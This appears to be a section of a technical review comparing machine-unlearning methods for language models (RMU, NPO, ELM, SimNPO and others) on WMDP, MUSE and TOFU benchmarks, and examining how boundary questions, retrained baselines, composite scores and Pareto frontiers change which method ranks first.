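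The boundary scores also suggest that these methods differ more in how much they remove than in how selectively they remove it. On Zephyr, sorting the five methods by target accuracy gives exactly the same order as sorting them by boundary accuracy, in both fields. The pattern is even clearer after subtracting the 25% that a model gets by guessing. These are the shares of above-chance accuracy that each method removed from Zephyr in biology:

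| Method | Hazardous questions | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 50% | 42% |
| RMU | 84% | 70% |
| OrthoGrad | 86% | 85% |
| ELM | 96% | 96% |
| NPO | 99% | 99% |

SimNPO also left half of the hazardous knowledge in place, so its 67% on the boundary questions doesn't show precision. RMU has the largest gap between the two columns, but with 100 questions, a boundary score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The one clear exception to the overall pattern is OrthoGrad on Llama in cybersecurity, which kept 57% on the boundary questions, while SimNPO kept 35% at the same target accuracy.

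### How far to trust the boundary questions

A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions. Diamant and colleagues used three language models to check the biology questions, because expert review would have taken too much time. One of the three, GPT-5.2, had written the questions.

The questions are probably also easier than intended. The prompt specified PhD-level biology, but before unlearning, Llama-3-8B answered all 100 questions correctly, compared with only 75% of MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. The wrong options may be easy to spot. A fall from 100% to 26% is still serious damage, perhaps more so if the questions are easy, but it may be weak evidence about expert knowledge.

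A model can also score low on boundary questions when it still has the knowledge. In a further test, Diamant and colleagues put other boundary questions and their answers before each question. ELM's boundary accuracy on Zephyr rose from 28% to 93%, so the model had kept most of this harmless biology and only needed a prompt to bring it out. These examples also raised its accuracy on hazardous questions, from 27% to 47%. The examples made almost no difference to ELM on Llama.

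For the other four methods, the examples made the results worse. RMU, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad all scored exactly 25% on both models, including SimNPO on Zephyr, which had scored 67% without examples. Eight identical scores are unlikely to be a coincidence, and most likely each model gave the same letter every time. The original models still scored 99% or 100% with the examples, so the format wasn't the problem. A user who pastes a few harmless biology questions into a prompt could stop these models from giving meaningful answers.

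### How far the damage spreads

To measure how far the damage from unlearning spreads, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, started from 584 topics in WMDP's biology questions and retrieved up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five questions per article, and about 353,000 questions remained after duplicates and faulty items were removed. They then tested publicly released versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unlearned with eight different methods, and plotted accuracy against each article's similarity to the target.

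All eight methods lowered accuracy most on topics close to the target, and for nearly all of them accuracy recovered on more distant topics. The recovery was smooth with ELM. GradDiff and TAR lowered accuracy at every distance, including on topics with almost no connection to biological weapons. The TAR result agrees with the loss of utility that Fan and colleagues found for that method. Without this evidence, TAR's entailment score of 0.00 might look like a success.

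Rinberg and colleagues found that accuracy fell much less on the nearest Wikipedia topics than on WMDP's own questions. They interpret this as evidence that the methods suppress particular wordings but leave the underlying concepts in place. This seems to conflict with WMDP++, where most methods lowered accuracy about as much on the harmless questions as on the hazardous ones.

The difference may come from how the questions were written. GPT-5.2 was told to imitate WMDP's style and depth, whereas the Wikipedia questions are based on encyclopedia articles. If unlearned models react to vocabulary and style, their accuracy will fall most on questions that resemble WMDP, whether or not those questions are dangerous. The choice of forget texts probably adds to this effect. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that WMDP's biology forget set includes the papers its questions come from, which makes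 those questions unusually close to the text used in unlearning.

### When chance accuracy is the wrong goal

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged that 20 of 128 sampled WMDP cybersecurity questions, or about 16%, don't test dangerous knowledge. This is a reason to doubt that 25%, which researchers usually treat as the ideal WMDP score, is ideal for cybersecurity.

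A perfectly selective method would leave the model's answers to those questions alone and reduce the rest to guessing. If Zephyr does as well on the harmless questions as on the whole test (44%), the ideal score is

$$0.16 \times 44\% + 0.84 \times 25\% \approx 28\%$$

If the model can answer all the harmless questions correctly, the ideal score rises to about 37%. RMU's published score of 28.2% happens to match the lower figure, but there is no evidence that the model still answers the harmless questions in particular. A method that lowers Zephyr's score to 25%, as OrthoGrad does, has probably removed too much, so a lower score in this range shouldn't count as a better result.

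### Why RMU's results vary so much

The studies agree that GradDiff is hard to use without serious damage, and that models can write better after RMU than after NPO. They disagree about what RMU does to MMLU. These are its scores after unlearning:

| Study | Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Khanna (published figures) | Zephyr-7B | – | 28% | 57% |
| Diamant and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 32% | 30% | 58% |
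| *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* | Zephyr-7B | 41% | 30% | 42% |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 27% | – | 60% |
| *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 47% | 28% | 57% |
| Diamant and colleagues, biology | Llama-3-8B | 25% | – | 40% |
| Diamant and colleagues, cybersecurity | Llama-3-8B | – | 27% | 23% |

RMU damaged Llama much more than Zephyr in Diamant and colleagues' tests, but the cause is more likely to be tuning than the models themselves. On Zephyr, they used the model that RMU's inventors had tuned and released, whereas on Llama they tuned RMU themselves. Fan and colleagues used RMU to remove almost as much biology knowledge from the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model and kept MMLU at 60%.

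The learning rate is an obvious possible cause. For cybersecurity, Diamant and colleagues used $10^{-4}$, ten times their rate for biology and twice the highest rate that Fan and colleagues tried. They say they chose settings that cut target accuracy sharply with little loss on MMLU, but the model scored 23% on MMLU, which is below chance. RMU's boundary scores on Llama therefore come from a model that had lost most of its general knowledge, so they are weak evidence about RMU's selectivity.

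*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports that Zephyr unlearned with RMU forgets less biology and scores lower on MMLU than the released RMU model. The lower MMLU score may partly reflect the test, which concentrates on subjects close to biology and cybersecurity. The paper also lists Llama's scores before unlearning as 47% for biology and 71% for cybersecurity, which would mean that RMU removed no biology knowledge. These two scores were probably swapped, since other studies find that Llama knows far more of WMDP's biology than of its cybersecurity.

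This variation affects how RMU compares with NPO. RMU has the higher MMLU score in Fan and colleagues' runs and wherever researchers used the released Zephyr model. NPO scores higher in Diamant and colleagues' runs on Llama (49% against 40% in biology). It also scores slightly higher in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* on Zephyr (44% against 42%), though NPO forgot less there. So a well-tuned RMU model beats the NPO models tested so far, but a badly tuned one may not.

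The evidence on ELM is also mixed. Llama retained more hazardous biology knowledge after ELM than after RMU or NPO in both studies that compared the three on target accuracy or written answers, but ELM was among the most thorough methods on Zephyr. Results also differ on resistance to attacks. RMU was the most resistant of five methods in WMDP++, but it was more vulnerable to attack prompts than NPO in the twelve-method study.

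Newer methods have not clearly overtaken RMU's 2024 release. Tang and Khanna tested five other methods on removing Zephyr's cybersecurity knowledge, with and without their own added loss, which separates forget texts from retain texts inside the model. Their best result came from SimNPO with the added loss. It forgot more than RMU (26.0% accuracy on the cybersecurity questions against 28.2%) but scored lower on MMLU (52.2% against 57.1%). Its combined score was slightly lower than RMU's (0.674 against 0.677), even though Tang and Khanna took RMU's figures from the release and did not tune it.

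*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports slightly better scores than RMU on both cybersecurity (26.5%) and MMLU (58.1%). Its figures for other methods come from the 2024 paper, so differences in the test set-up could account for such a small lead. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and redirects the activations while the model runs. It could suit a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it offers much less protection for a model that people can download, because anyone with the original weights can run them without the redirection.

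## Copyrighted text, and why rankings change between tasks

RMU usually removes hazardous knowledge better than NPO, but NPO seems to do better on the Harry Potter novels. Much of this reversal disappears when both tasks use questions that need written answers. NPO then causes more forgetting than RMU on both tasks, and RMU preserves more ability. The gaps still differ in size between tasks, and the choice of retain data and settings probably explains much of that.

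### What MUSE found in 2024

Lee and colleagues tested eight methods on BBC articles and the Harry Potter novels. Six of them were versions of gradient ascent and NPO: each method alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, and with a KL retain loss. The other two methods first train the model further on the forget set until it overfits, which produces a "reinforced" model. **Task vectors** then subtract the change in weights that this extra training caused:

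$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_0 - (\theta_{\text{reinforced}} - \theta_0)$$

**WHP** (short for "Who's Harry Potter") leaves the weights alone and adjusts the probability of each next token as the model writes:

$$p_{\text{unlearned}} = p_0 - \alpha\,(p_{\text{reinforced}} - p_0)$$

Tokens that the extra training made more likely become less likely in the output. The results on the novels were:

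| Method | VerbMem | KnowMem | PrivLeak | Questions on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5% | 66.9 |
| Retrained reference model | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0% | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0% | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training (GradDiff) | 0.0 | 0.0 | −26.5% | 10.7 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 16.0 | 21.9 | −40.2% | 37.2 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | −24.3% | 0.0 |
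| NPO + retain training | 0.0 | 0.0 | −30.8% | 22.8 |
| NPO + KL | 17.0 | 25.0 | −43.5% | 44.6 |
| Task vectors | 99.7 | 52.4 | −57.5% | 64.7 |
| WHP | 18.0 | 55.7 | +56.5% | 63.6 |

No method came close to a passing PrivLeak score, and most made the model lose much of the knowledge it was supposed to keep. Lee and colleagues concluded that these methods weren't ready for real use. In their introduction, they call task vectors especially effective at removing memorized text, but their own table shows that the model still recited the novels almost perfectly after unlearning with task vectors.

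WHP's result is better than it looks if the concern is copyright. Copyright protects an author's wording, not the facts of a plot, so VerbMem matters most. WHP cut VerbMem from 99.8 to 18.0, close to the retrained model, and lost only 3.3 points on the retain questions. It did worse on News, where the retain score fell from 55.2 to 28.3. WHP also has to run two models at once.

The stopping rule may have hurt the other methods. Lee and colleagues stopped each run after the first epoch in which the retain score fell below the retrained model's, or after ten epochs if it never did. On Books, the retain score started at 66.9, below the retrained model's 74.5, so most runs probably stopped after one epoch. By then gradient ascent and plain NPO had destroyed the model, though an earlier checkpoint might have been usable.

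When Lee and colleagues enlarged the News forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, the retain scores of the gradient ascent and NPO variants fell. The scores also tended to fall when they split the same text into four requests and unlearned them one after another.

### Later results on the same texts

Later runs of the same methods produced quite different scores. Fan and colleagues report an NPO model that scores 2.1 on questions about the novels but 55.3 on the retain questions, more than twice the 22.8 that Lee and colleagues got with NPO and retain training.

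In *Stable Forgetting*, Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) improved on GradDiff for News by limiting how far the weights could move. They froze the original weights and trained small added matrices, passing their product through a sine function to keep every added weight within fixed limits. VerbMem fell to 0.8 and KnowMem to 5.2, and the retain score was 42.1.

They say that their method is the only one to satisfy all of MUSE's safety criteria. But its PrivLeak of 8.3% is outside the benchmark's 5% margin, and its KnowMem score of 5.2 is over-forgetting, since the retrained model scores 33.1. Their baseline scores also need to be treated with caution. They took most of them from earlier papers, and one row gives GradDiff a retain score of 109.4 on a scale that stops at 100. That number evidently belongs in the PrivLeak column, which would make GradDiff's retain score 6.7, compared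 with 27.3 in Lee and colleagues' run.

Liao and colleagues looked at whether models refuse questions about the books. Their own method, TRU, scored 8.5 out of 10 for clear refusals, and IdkNLL came next with 5.0. NPO and RMU both scored 0.

### NPO and RMU on two tasks

Fan and colleagues tested NPO and RMU on both hazardous biology and the novels:

| Test | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 28% | 27% |
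| WMDP biology, written answers (entailment) | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| MMLU after unlearning biology | 46% | 60% |
| Questions about the novels (KnowMem) | 2.1 | 24.4 |
| Questions on the Books retain set | 55.3 | 59.6 |

On the biology multiple-choice test, RMU and NPO forget equally, but RMU retains far more ability. On Books, NPO removes far more at a similar retain score. Based on those rows alone, RMU would be the better choice for biology and NPO for books. However, these results are at full precision, and storing the models in 4 bits changes the Books scores a lot.

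The row for written answers suggests that the question format causes much of this contrast. Both methods score near chance on multiple choice, so they can't differ much there. KnowMem scores can fall to zero, which leaves more room for a difference. When the biology questions require written answers, NPO scores lower than RMU, as it does on Books. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) also found that the amount of forgetting depended strongly on the task format, for every method it tested.

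The retrained model scores 28.9 on Books because it was trained on the fan wiki, which covers much of the plot, so a score near zero isn't the right goal here either. RMU's score of 24.4 is 4.5 points below the retrained model's, while NPO's 2.1 is almost 27 points below. If the aim is to match a model that was never trained on the novels, RMU did better on forgetting as well as retention.

The two retention tests also measure different things. MMLU covers subjects that neither method trained on directly. The Books score comes from questions about the retain set, which the training is designed to protect. NPO could have damaged general ability as much on Books as on WMDP, and the Books score wouldn't show it.

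### Why the gaps change size

One likely cause is how similar the forget and retain sets are. They are very similar in MUSE News, where Lee and colleagues divided the articles at random, and much less similar in MUSE Books. With NPO and retain training, the News score fell by 15% on forget questions and by 27% on retain questions, so the method did more harm to the knowledge it should have kept than to the knowledge it should have removed. On Books, the scores fell by 100% and 66%, respectively. The two tasks also use different base models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity, but the difference is large.

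Ataee and Triantafillou ran their twelve methods on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP and found a similar contrast in the weights' sensitivity to different texts. On WMDP, NPO changed Llama-3.1-8B's sensitivity to the hazardous texts by 6% and to harmless texts from the same fields by 12%. On MUSE's Books benchmark, it changed sensitivity to the novels by 13% and to the related texts by 0.03%. SimNPO's effect was also more localized on Books than on WMDP.

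The retain set could explain this. On Books, it contains the related texts, so training protects them directly. The WMDP retain set is Wikitext, which does little to protect ordinary virology. A fixed text may also be easier to isolate than a broad field, because the novels have their own wording while hazardous and harmless virology share most of their vocabulary. The Books result fits both explanations, and using harmless biology as the retain set for WMDP would help separate them, though it risks reteaching the target knowledge.

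Another possible cause is that models learned the novels through fine-tuning but the knowledge WMDP tests through pretraining. *PULSE* (2025), a benchmark for models that process images, criticizes TOFU and MUSE for testing only knowledge added by fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared the two kinds of knowledge directly, also in models that process images. It paired real faces with invented people and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and used fine-tuning to teach the invented ones. Performance on the invented items collapsed much faster during unlearning. The paper suggests that facts added by fine-tuning are less entangled with the model's other knowledge, and that some unlearning methods simply reverse the fine-tuning.

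That is good evidence that planted knowledge is easier to remove, but it doesn't by itself explain a change in ranking, because an easier task should help both methods. It could help NPO more, since NPO lowers the probability of the sentences that fine-tuning made more likely, while RMU only disturbs activations. The image experiments don't test this.

Settings may matter more than any of these causes. In Lee and colleagues' Books runs, NPO's KnowMem was 0.0 with ordinary retain training and 25.0 with a KL loss. Changing the retain loss alone made a difference about as large as the gap between NPO and RMU in Fan and colleagues' table.

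Liao and colleagues' experiments show what can happen when settings come from somewhere else. They used the default settings of a shared code library for most methods, but for RMU they followed its inventors, who had developed it on WMDP. These are averages of their language-model grades for the readability, specificity and logic of answers to retain questions, each out of 10:

| Task | Before unlearning | NPO | RMU |
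|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 4.2 | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| TOFU, 20 authors | 8.1 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| MUSE Books | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

RMU's large lead appears only on WMDP, the task its settings came from. (The Books row means little because the original model scored so badly.) NPO's settings were also a poor fit for WMDP. With NPO, Zephyr-7B's MMLU score fell to 23%, whereas Diamant and colleagues got 42% with the same method and model, at almost the same accuracy on the hazardous questions. That 19-point difference is larger than the 14-point gap between NPO and RMU in Fan and colleagues' results.

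### Untraining and unlearning

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Eleni Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two different goals. (Peter Triantafillou co-wrote the twelve-method study above.) *Untraining* removes the effect of training on particular examples. *Unlearning*, in their narrower sense, removes a whole concept or behaviour, and the forget set may be only a sample of it.

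Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the training procedure, $D$ the training data, $S$ the forget set and $S^{\text{full}}$ all the training examples of the concept. The ideal results are

$$\text{untraining: } \mathcal{A}(D \setminus S) \qquad\qquad \text{unlearning: } \mathcal{A}(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$$

Retraining with a different random seed gives slightly different weights, so the goal is to match the distribution of retrained models. For untraining, the usual test takes any set $R$ of possible models and requires

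$$\Pr[\text{retrained} \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in R] + \delta$$

and the same with the two models swapped. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean a closer match.

Suppose a model has learned to recognize shapes, and the forget set contains two circles and a star. The rest of the training data has plenty of circles but few stars. After untraining, the model still recognizes the two circles because it can learn circles from the remaining examples, but it no longer recognizes the star. After unlearning, it fails on every circle and star. If the forget set contains every example of the concept, untraining and unlearning have the same goal.

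Ataee and Triantafillou distinguish untraining, such as deleting a user's data, from unlearning, such as removing a dangerous behaviour. They class WMDP as unlearning and put TOFU and MUSE News closer to untraining. They place MUSE Books in between, because the novels are particular texts that also describe a single fictional world.

On Books, the target for untraining is the retrained model's 28.9, and RMU comes much closer to it than NPO does. Unlearning the whole world of Harry Potter would require the model to forget the wiki too. NPO's model answers almost no questions about the novels but still scores 55.3 on the wiki, so it achieves neither goal. MUSE Books would penalize a method that achieved the broader goal, because it counts forgetting the wiki as damage.

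The distinction between the two goals explains less about other reversals. On TOFU, the goals coincide because the forget set contains everything the model ever learned about an invented author. GradDiff still drops from first place to last on TOFU when the score includes privacy, because it over-forgets, which is an error under either goal. Losing knowledge of unrelated MMLU subjects is also an error under either goal, so the distinction can't explain why NPO trails RMU by 14 points after unlearning biology.

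It also can't explain changes between models on a single task. In Ataee and Triantafillou's WMDP runs, RMU barely changed Qwen3-32B. It affected the Llama models most on the hazardous texts, but it affected Zephyr at least as much on harmless texts from the same fields as on the hazardous ones.

They suggest the distinction explains why most methods hardly changed the weights' sensitivity on TOFU and MUSE News, since undoing a short fine-tune may need only a small change. But they point out that failing to forget would produce the same result.

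### Which benchmark fits which purpose

A developer should therefore choose the benchmark and its target score before comparing methods. The evidence so far points to these choices:

| Purpose | Benchmark and target | Methods that have done well |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a person's records | TOFU: match the retrained model | SimNPO in two comparisons; NPO and AltPO in one of them |
| Stop a model from reciting a book | MUSE Books: VerbMem close to the retrained model's | WHP; NPO with a KL loss, at a higher cost |
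| Hide that a text was ever in the training data | MUSE: PrivLeak within 5% of zero | None of the eight methods tested in 2024 |
| Stop a model from answering questions about a book | MUSE Books: KnowMem near zero | NPO, in Fan and colleagues' run |
| Refuse questions clearly | MUSE or WMDP: graded replies | TRU, in its inventors' tests |
| Remove hazardous knowledge | WMDP: multiple choice near chance, plus written answers and harmless questions from the same field | RMU, with careful tuning |

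## Weighing forgetting against retained ability: single scores and frontiers

Even when the benchmark and target are fixed, one method often produces more forgetting while another preserves more ability. One method clearly beats another only if it does at least as well on both measures and better on one. The results that no other result beats this way form the Pareto frontier. Picking a winner from the frontier requires deciding how much ability a given amount of forgetting is worth. Every formula for a single score has such a trade-off built in, often without its users noticing.

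WMDP++ adds harmless "boundary" questions to WMDP. In its biology results for Zephyr-7B, four of the five methods can come first, depending on the formula used to combine forgetting and retained ability into a single score.

### One set of results, several winners

In Diamant and colleagues' biology results, NPO has the lowest accuracy on the hazardous questions (25.3%) and RMU has the highest MMLU score (57.6%). ELM is close to NPO on the hazardous questions (26.6%) and falls between NPO and RMU on MMLU (52.8%). None of the three beats another on both tests, so all three are on the frontier. OrthoGrad is not on the frontier because ELM beats it on both tests, though by only 0.07 points on MMLU. SimNPO is well behind ELM and RMU on both tests.

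A single score needs both results on a common scale. If chance accuracy (25%) counts as complete forgetting, and the original model's 65.9% counts as none, RMU's forgetting is

$$F = \frac{0.6591 - 0.3166}{0.6591 - 0.25} = 0.84$$

The simplest measure of retained utility is the share of the original MMLU score that the model keeps:

$$U = \frac{0.5761}{0.5869} = 0.98$$

The arithmetic mean, $(F+U)/2$, gives RMU 0.91 and ELM 0.93. Its weakness is that it lets one score make up for the other completely. The original model, which has forgotten nothing, gets 0.5. The harmonic mean avoids this:

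$$\text{harmonic mean} = \frac{2FU}{F+U}$$

For RMU this is $2 \times 0.84 \times 0.98 / 1.82 = 0.90$, and for ELM it is 0.93, so ELM still wins.

But a model that guesses every answer still gets 25% on MMLU, which is 43% of the original score. With $F=1$ and $U=0.43$, its harmonic mean is 0.60, almost the same as SimNPO's 0.61. It makes more sense to measure MMLU above chance as well:

$$U = \frac{0.5761 - 0.25}{0.5869 - 0.25} = 0.97$$

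This hardly changes RMU's utility, but ELM's drops from 0.90 to 0.82, and RMU now wins. These are the harmonic means for all five methods with four measures of utility:

| Method | Forgetting | MMLU, share of original | MMLU above chance | Boundary, share of original | Boundary above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| ELM | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
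| NPO | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| SimNPO | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| OrthoGrad | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

RMU also ranks first if the boundary questions replace MMLU and utility is the share of the original score retained. If utility on the same questions is measured above chance, SimNPO ranks first, even though it forgets the least. The other methods lost so much knowledge of harmless biology that this lowers their harmonic means more than forgetting too little lowers SimNPO's.

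Most of these leads are too small to trust. The standard error of RMU's accuracy on the 1,273 hazardous questions is about 1.3 points, enough to move its harmonic mean by about 0.02. RMU leads ELM by 0.01 when MMLU above chance measures utility. SimNPO's lead of 0.09 is also about the size of the sampling error, because there are only 100 boundary questions. The safer conclusion is that ELM and RMU are tied when MMLU measures utility, and that ELM falls well behind when the boundary questions measure it.

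The choice of mean matters most when one score is close to zero. In Dorna and colleagues' TOFU ranking, which uses the harmonic mean, GradDiff comes last with a privacy score of 0.003. An arithmetic mean would move it up to second place with an overall score of 0.59, behind SimNPO at 0.65.

Dorna and colleagues also use harmonic means inside the forgetting, privacy and utility scores, which makes the overall score even more sensitive to a single low value. Suppose a method gets 0.6 on three of the four membership inference attacks and 0.02 on the other. Its privacy score is 0.07, and even with perfect forgetting and utility, its overall score can't exceed 0.19. This sensitivity may be right for a company that must not reveal a deletion, since an attacker can choose the attack that works best. For other purposes, it lets one fragile metric determine the ranking.

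### Weights and utility floors

A weighted mean, $wF + (1-w)U$, at least makes explicit how much forgetting counts relative to retained ability. With MMLU measured above chance, RMU scores highest on Zephyr if forgetting gets less than 54% of the weight, ELM from there to about 90%, and NPO above that. Few developers could say whether they would give forgetting 50% or 60% of the weight, yet that choice changes which method ranks first here.

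A utility floor is easier to choose, because the developer only has to decide how much ability the model can lose. The best method is then the one that produces the most forgetting without taking the model below the floor. If the model must keep 90% of its above-chance MMLU score, only RMU qualifies. With a floor of 80%, ELM is best, and with a floor of 50%, NPO is. A floor ignores any ability above the minimum, and it can miss losses that its test doesn't measure. For example, RMU passes the 90% floor on MMLU but keeps just 30% of the above-chance score on the boundary questions.

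### Why average ranks depend on who else is in the table

Average ranks, which Fan and colleagues used for their twelve methods, need no common scale. But they ignore the size of each gap, and a method's average can change when another method is added to the comparison.

On Zephyr, NPO, ELM and RMU would tie if they were the only methods. NPO comes first on forgetting and third on MMLU, RMU does the reverse, and ELM comes second on both, so each averages 2.0. The table below adds OrthoGrad and then SimNPO, neither of which is on the frontier:

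| Method | Three methods | With OrthoGrad | With OrthoGrad and SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| RMU | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| NPO | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| OrthoGrad | – | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| SimNPO | – | – | 4.5 |

OrthoGrad forgets more than RMU and scores higher on MMLU than NPO, so adding it lowers each of them by one place on one test. ELM doesn't drop on any test, so it alone ranks first. Adding SimNPO then moves RMU ahead of NPO. These rankings change even though the results for the original three methods stay the same.

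ELM's win is also fragile. If OrthoGrad had answered about ten more of MMLU's 14,042 questions correctly, it would have outscored ELM on that test, and all four methods in the four-way comparison would have tied at an average rank of 2.5. Average ranks are therefore a poor basis for choosing between close methods, especially if the table includes several weak variants of one approach.

### Restoring utility before comparing forgetting

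Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, apply a utility floor in a different way. Instead of rejecting a damaged model, they repair it by mixing its weights with the original model's:

$$\theta_{\text{mixed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

The mixed model is the original model at $\alpha=0$ and the unlearned one at $\alpha=1$. In between, forgetting and damage both tend to increase with $\alpha$. The researchers look for the largest $\alpha$ at which the model keeps a chosen share of its original score on data it should remember, then compare how much each mixed model has forgotten. Because the relationship is roughly monotonic, they can find this $\alpha$ by repeatedly halving the range, without further training. They argue that tuning each method to reach the same utility would take far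 more computing and often fails, because small changes in the settings can cause large changes in the model.

They tested six methods on TOFU with Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B. They used extraction strength to measure both forgetting and retention. The floor was 95% of the original retention score for Phi-1.5 and 90% for Llama. These are Llama's scores when the target was 10 of the 200 authors:

| Method | Retain, as trained | Forget, as trained | Retain, after mixing | Forget, after mixing |
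|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.77 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| NPO + KL | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

Before mixing, gradient ascent has destroyed the model, so its forgetting seems perfect. When mixing restores the model's ability to recall the other authors, most of the forgotten answers come back too. With mixing, NPO and gradient ascent with a KL loss both recover the knowledge they were meant to retain, while still forgetting nearly everything they were meant to forget.

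No method won at every size of forget set. These are the forget scores after mixing, where lower is better:

| Method | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| GradDiff | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| NPO + KL | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| IdkNLL, no retain loss | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
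| RMU | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers have dismissed gradient ascent too quickly, since it works well with a properly weighted retain loss. They think NPO stops unlearning too early because the weight it gives each answer falls almost to zero soon after the first pass through the forget set. On Phi-1.5, plain gradient ascent had the lowest forget scores for 10 and 20 authors. But for 10 authors, its score on reworded answers fell only from 0.237 to 0.235, so it had mostly suppressed the exact wording.

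Mixing is good at exposing methods that forget only by breaking the model, but its ranking of the methods that work is less convincing. After mixing, the Llama models in the 10-author test kept between 86% and 94% of the original retention score. Several fell below the 90% floor, probably because the search returns the last mixture it tried, even if that mixture failed. Neighbouring settings can also give very different results. For 20 authors, GradDiff's forget score was 0.29 with a retain weight of 1, 0.10 with a weight of 2 and 0.32 with a weight of 4. GradDiff ranked first at only one of these weights, and gradient ascent with a KL loss would have overtaken it at the other two.

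RMU's poor result probably reflects this experiment more than the method. Its retention score before mixing was zero at every forget-set size, and the researchers tuned the layer and the size of the random target but not the weight on the retain loss. Averaging such a badly damaged model with the original won't necessarily produce the model that gentler training would have. The floor also covers only the model's memory of other TOFU answers, not its fluency or general knowledge.

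Dorna and colleagues criticize how Wang and colleagues chose extraction strength as their metric. Wang and colleagues looked for metrics whose scores before and after an attack had a strong linear relationship. Dorna and colleagues argue that a metric should first be shown to detect whether a model has the knowledge, since its scores can be stable under attack even when it fails to do so. They also prefer to compare the effect of an intervention with its effect on a retrained model. Extraction strength still ranked first in their own tests, so their objection doesn't undermine the choice of metric on TOFU.

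The lack of a retrained model matters more for the ranking. The mixing test always counts lower extraction strength as better, even below the level a retrained model would reach, which helps explain why GradDiff does so well here and so badly when the score includes privacy. Wang and colleagues avoided retrained models because producing them takes a lot of computation, and they acknowledge that measuring how much of the data's influence has been removed without using such a model remains an unsolved problem.

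### Reporting the frontier over many runs

Every comparison above uses one run per method, and a different run might strike a different balance between forgetting and retained ability. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, instead plot the results of many runs and compare the frontier each method reaches. They use these frontiers to test their own method, PINT, which is designed to make the model's internal state statistically independent of the next token in a text it should forget.

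At each position in a forget text, the final layer produces a vector, and the model uses it to predict the next token. For a batch of $m$ positions, PINT's forget loss is

$$\ell_f = \frac{1}{m^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

$K_{ij}$ measures how similar the vectors at positions $i$ and $j$ are, $L_{ij}$ is 1 if the same token follows both positions and 0 otherwise, and $H$ subtracts the averages. The loss is high if positions with the same next token have similar vectors, because the token can then be predicted from the vectors. The retain loss keeps the vectors for retain texts close to the original ones. Shkabrii and colleagues prove that exact memorization exceeds the level expected from guessing by at most $C\sqrt{\ell_f}$, with $\ell_f$ computed over all forget positions. The factor $C$ depends on the model, so reducing the loss lowers this limit only if $C$ doesn't grow enough to cancel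 the reduction. In their experiments, any growth in $C$ was too small to do so.

The comparison included PINT and six other methods on eight tasks: the three TOFU forget sets, both parts of MUSE, the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, and a set of "Gaussian poisons". In the poison task, some training sequences had random noise added, and a statistical test checks whether the model still carries a trace of that noise. The search covered about 2,400 settings, or roughly 40 for each method on each task.

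To summarize each frontier in one number, they compute the area under it. With $F_i$ and $U_i$ for the forgetting and utility of run $i$, both scaled from 0 to 1,

$$\text{area} = \int_0^1 \max\{U_i : F_i \ge f\}\,df$$

For each level of forgetting $f$, the score takes the best utility among the runs that forget at least that much. A method that reaches the target without losing utility scores 1. PINT averaged 0.95, and no other method exceeded 0.90. On six of the eight tasks, PINT was first or within 1% of the best method.

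Frontiers also show results that a single run can miss. On MUSE News, when forgetting is measured by word-for-word recall, plain gradient ascent can forget as much as the retrained model while keeping 83% of its utility, compared with 68% for RMU and 91% for PINT. In Lee and colleagues' single run on the same benchmark, gradient ascent destroyed the model. But when forgetting is measured by questions about the articles, every method loses at least a third of its utility before it forgets as much as the retrained model.

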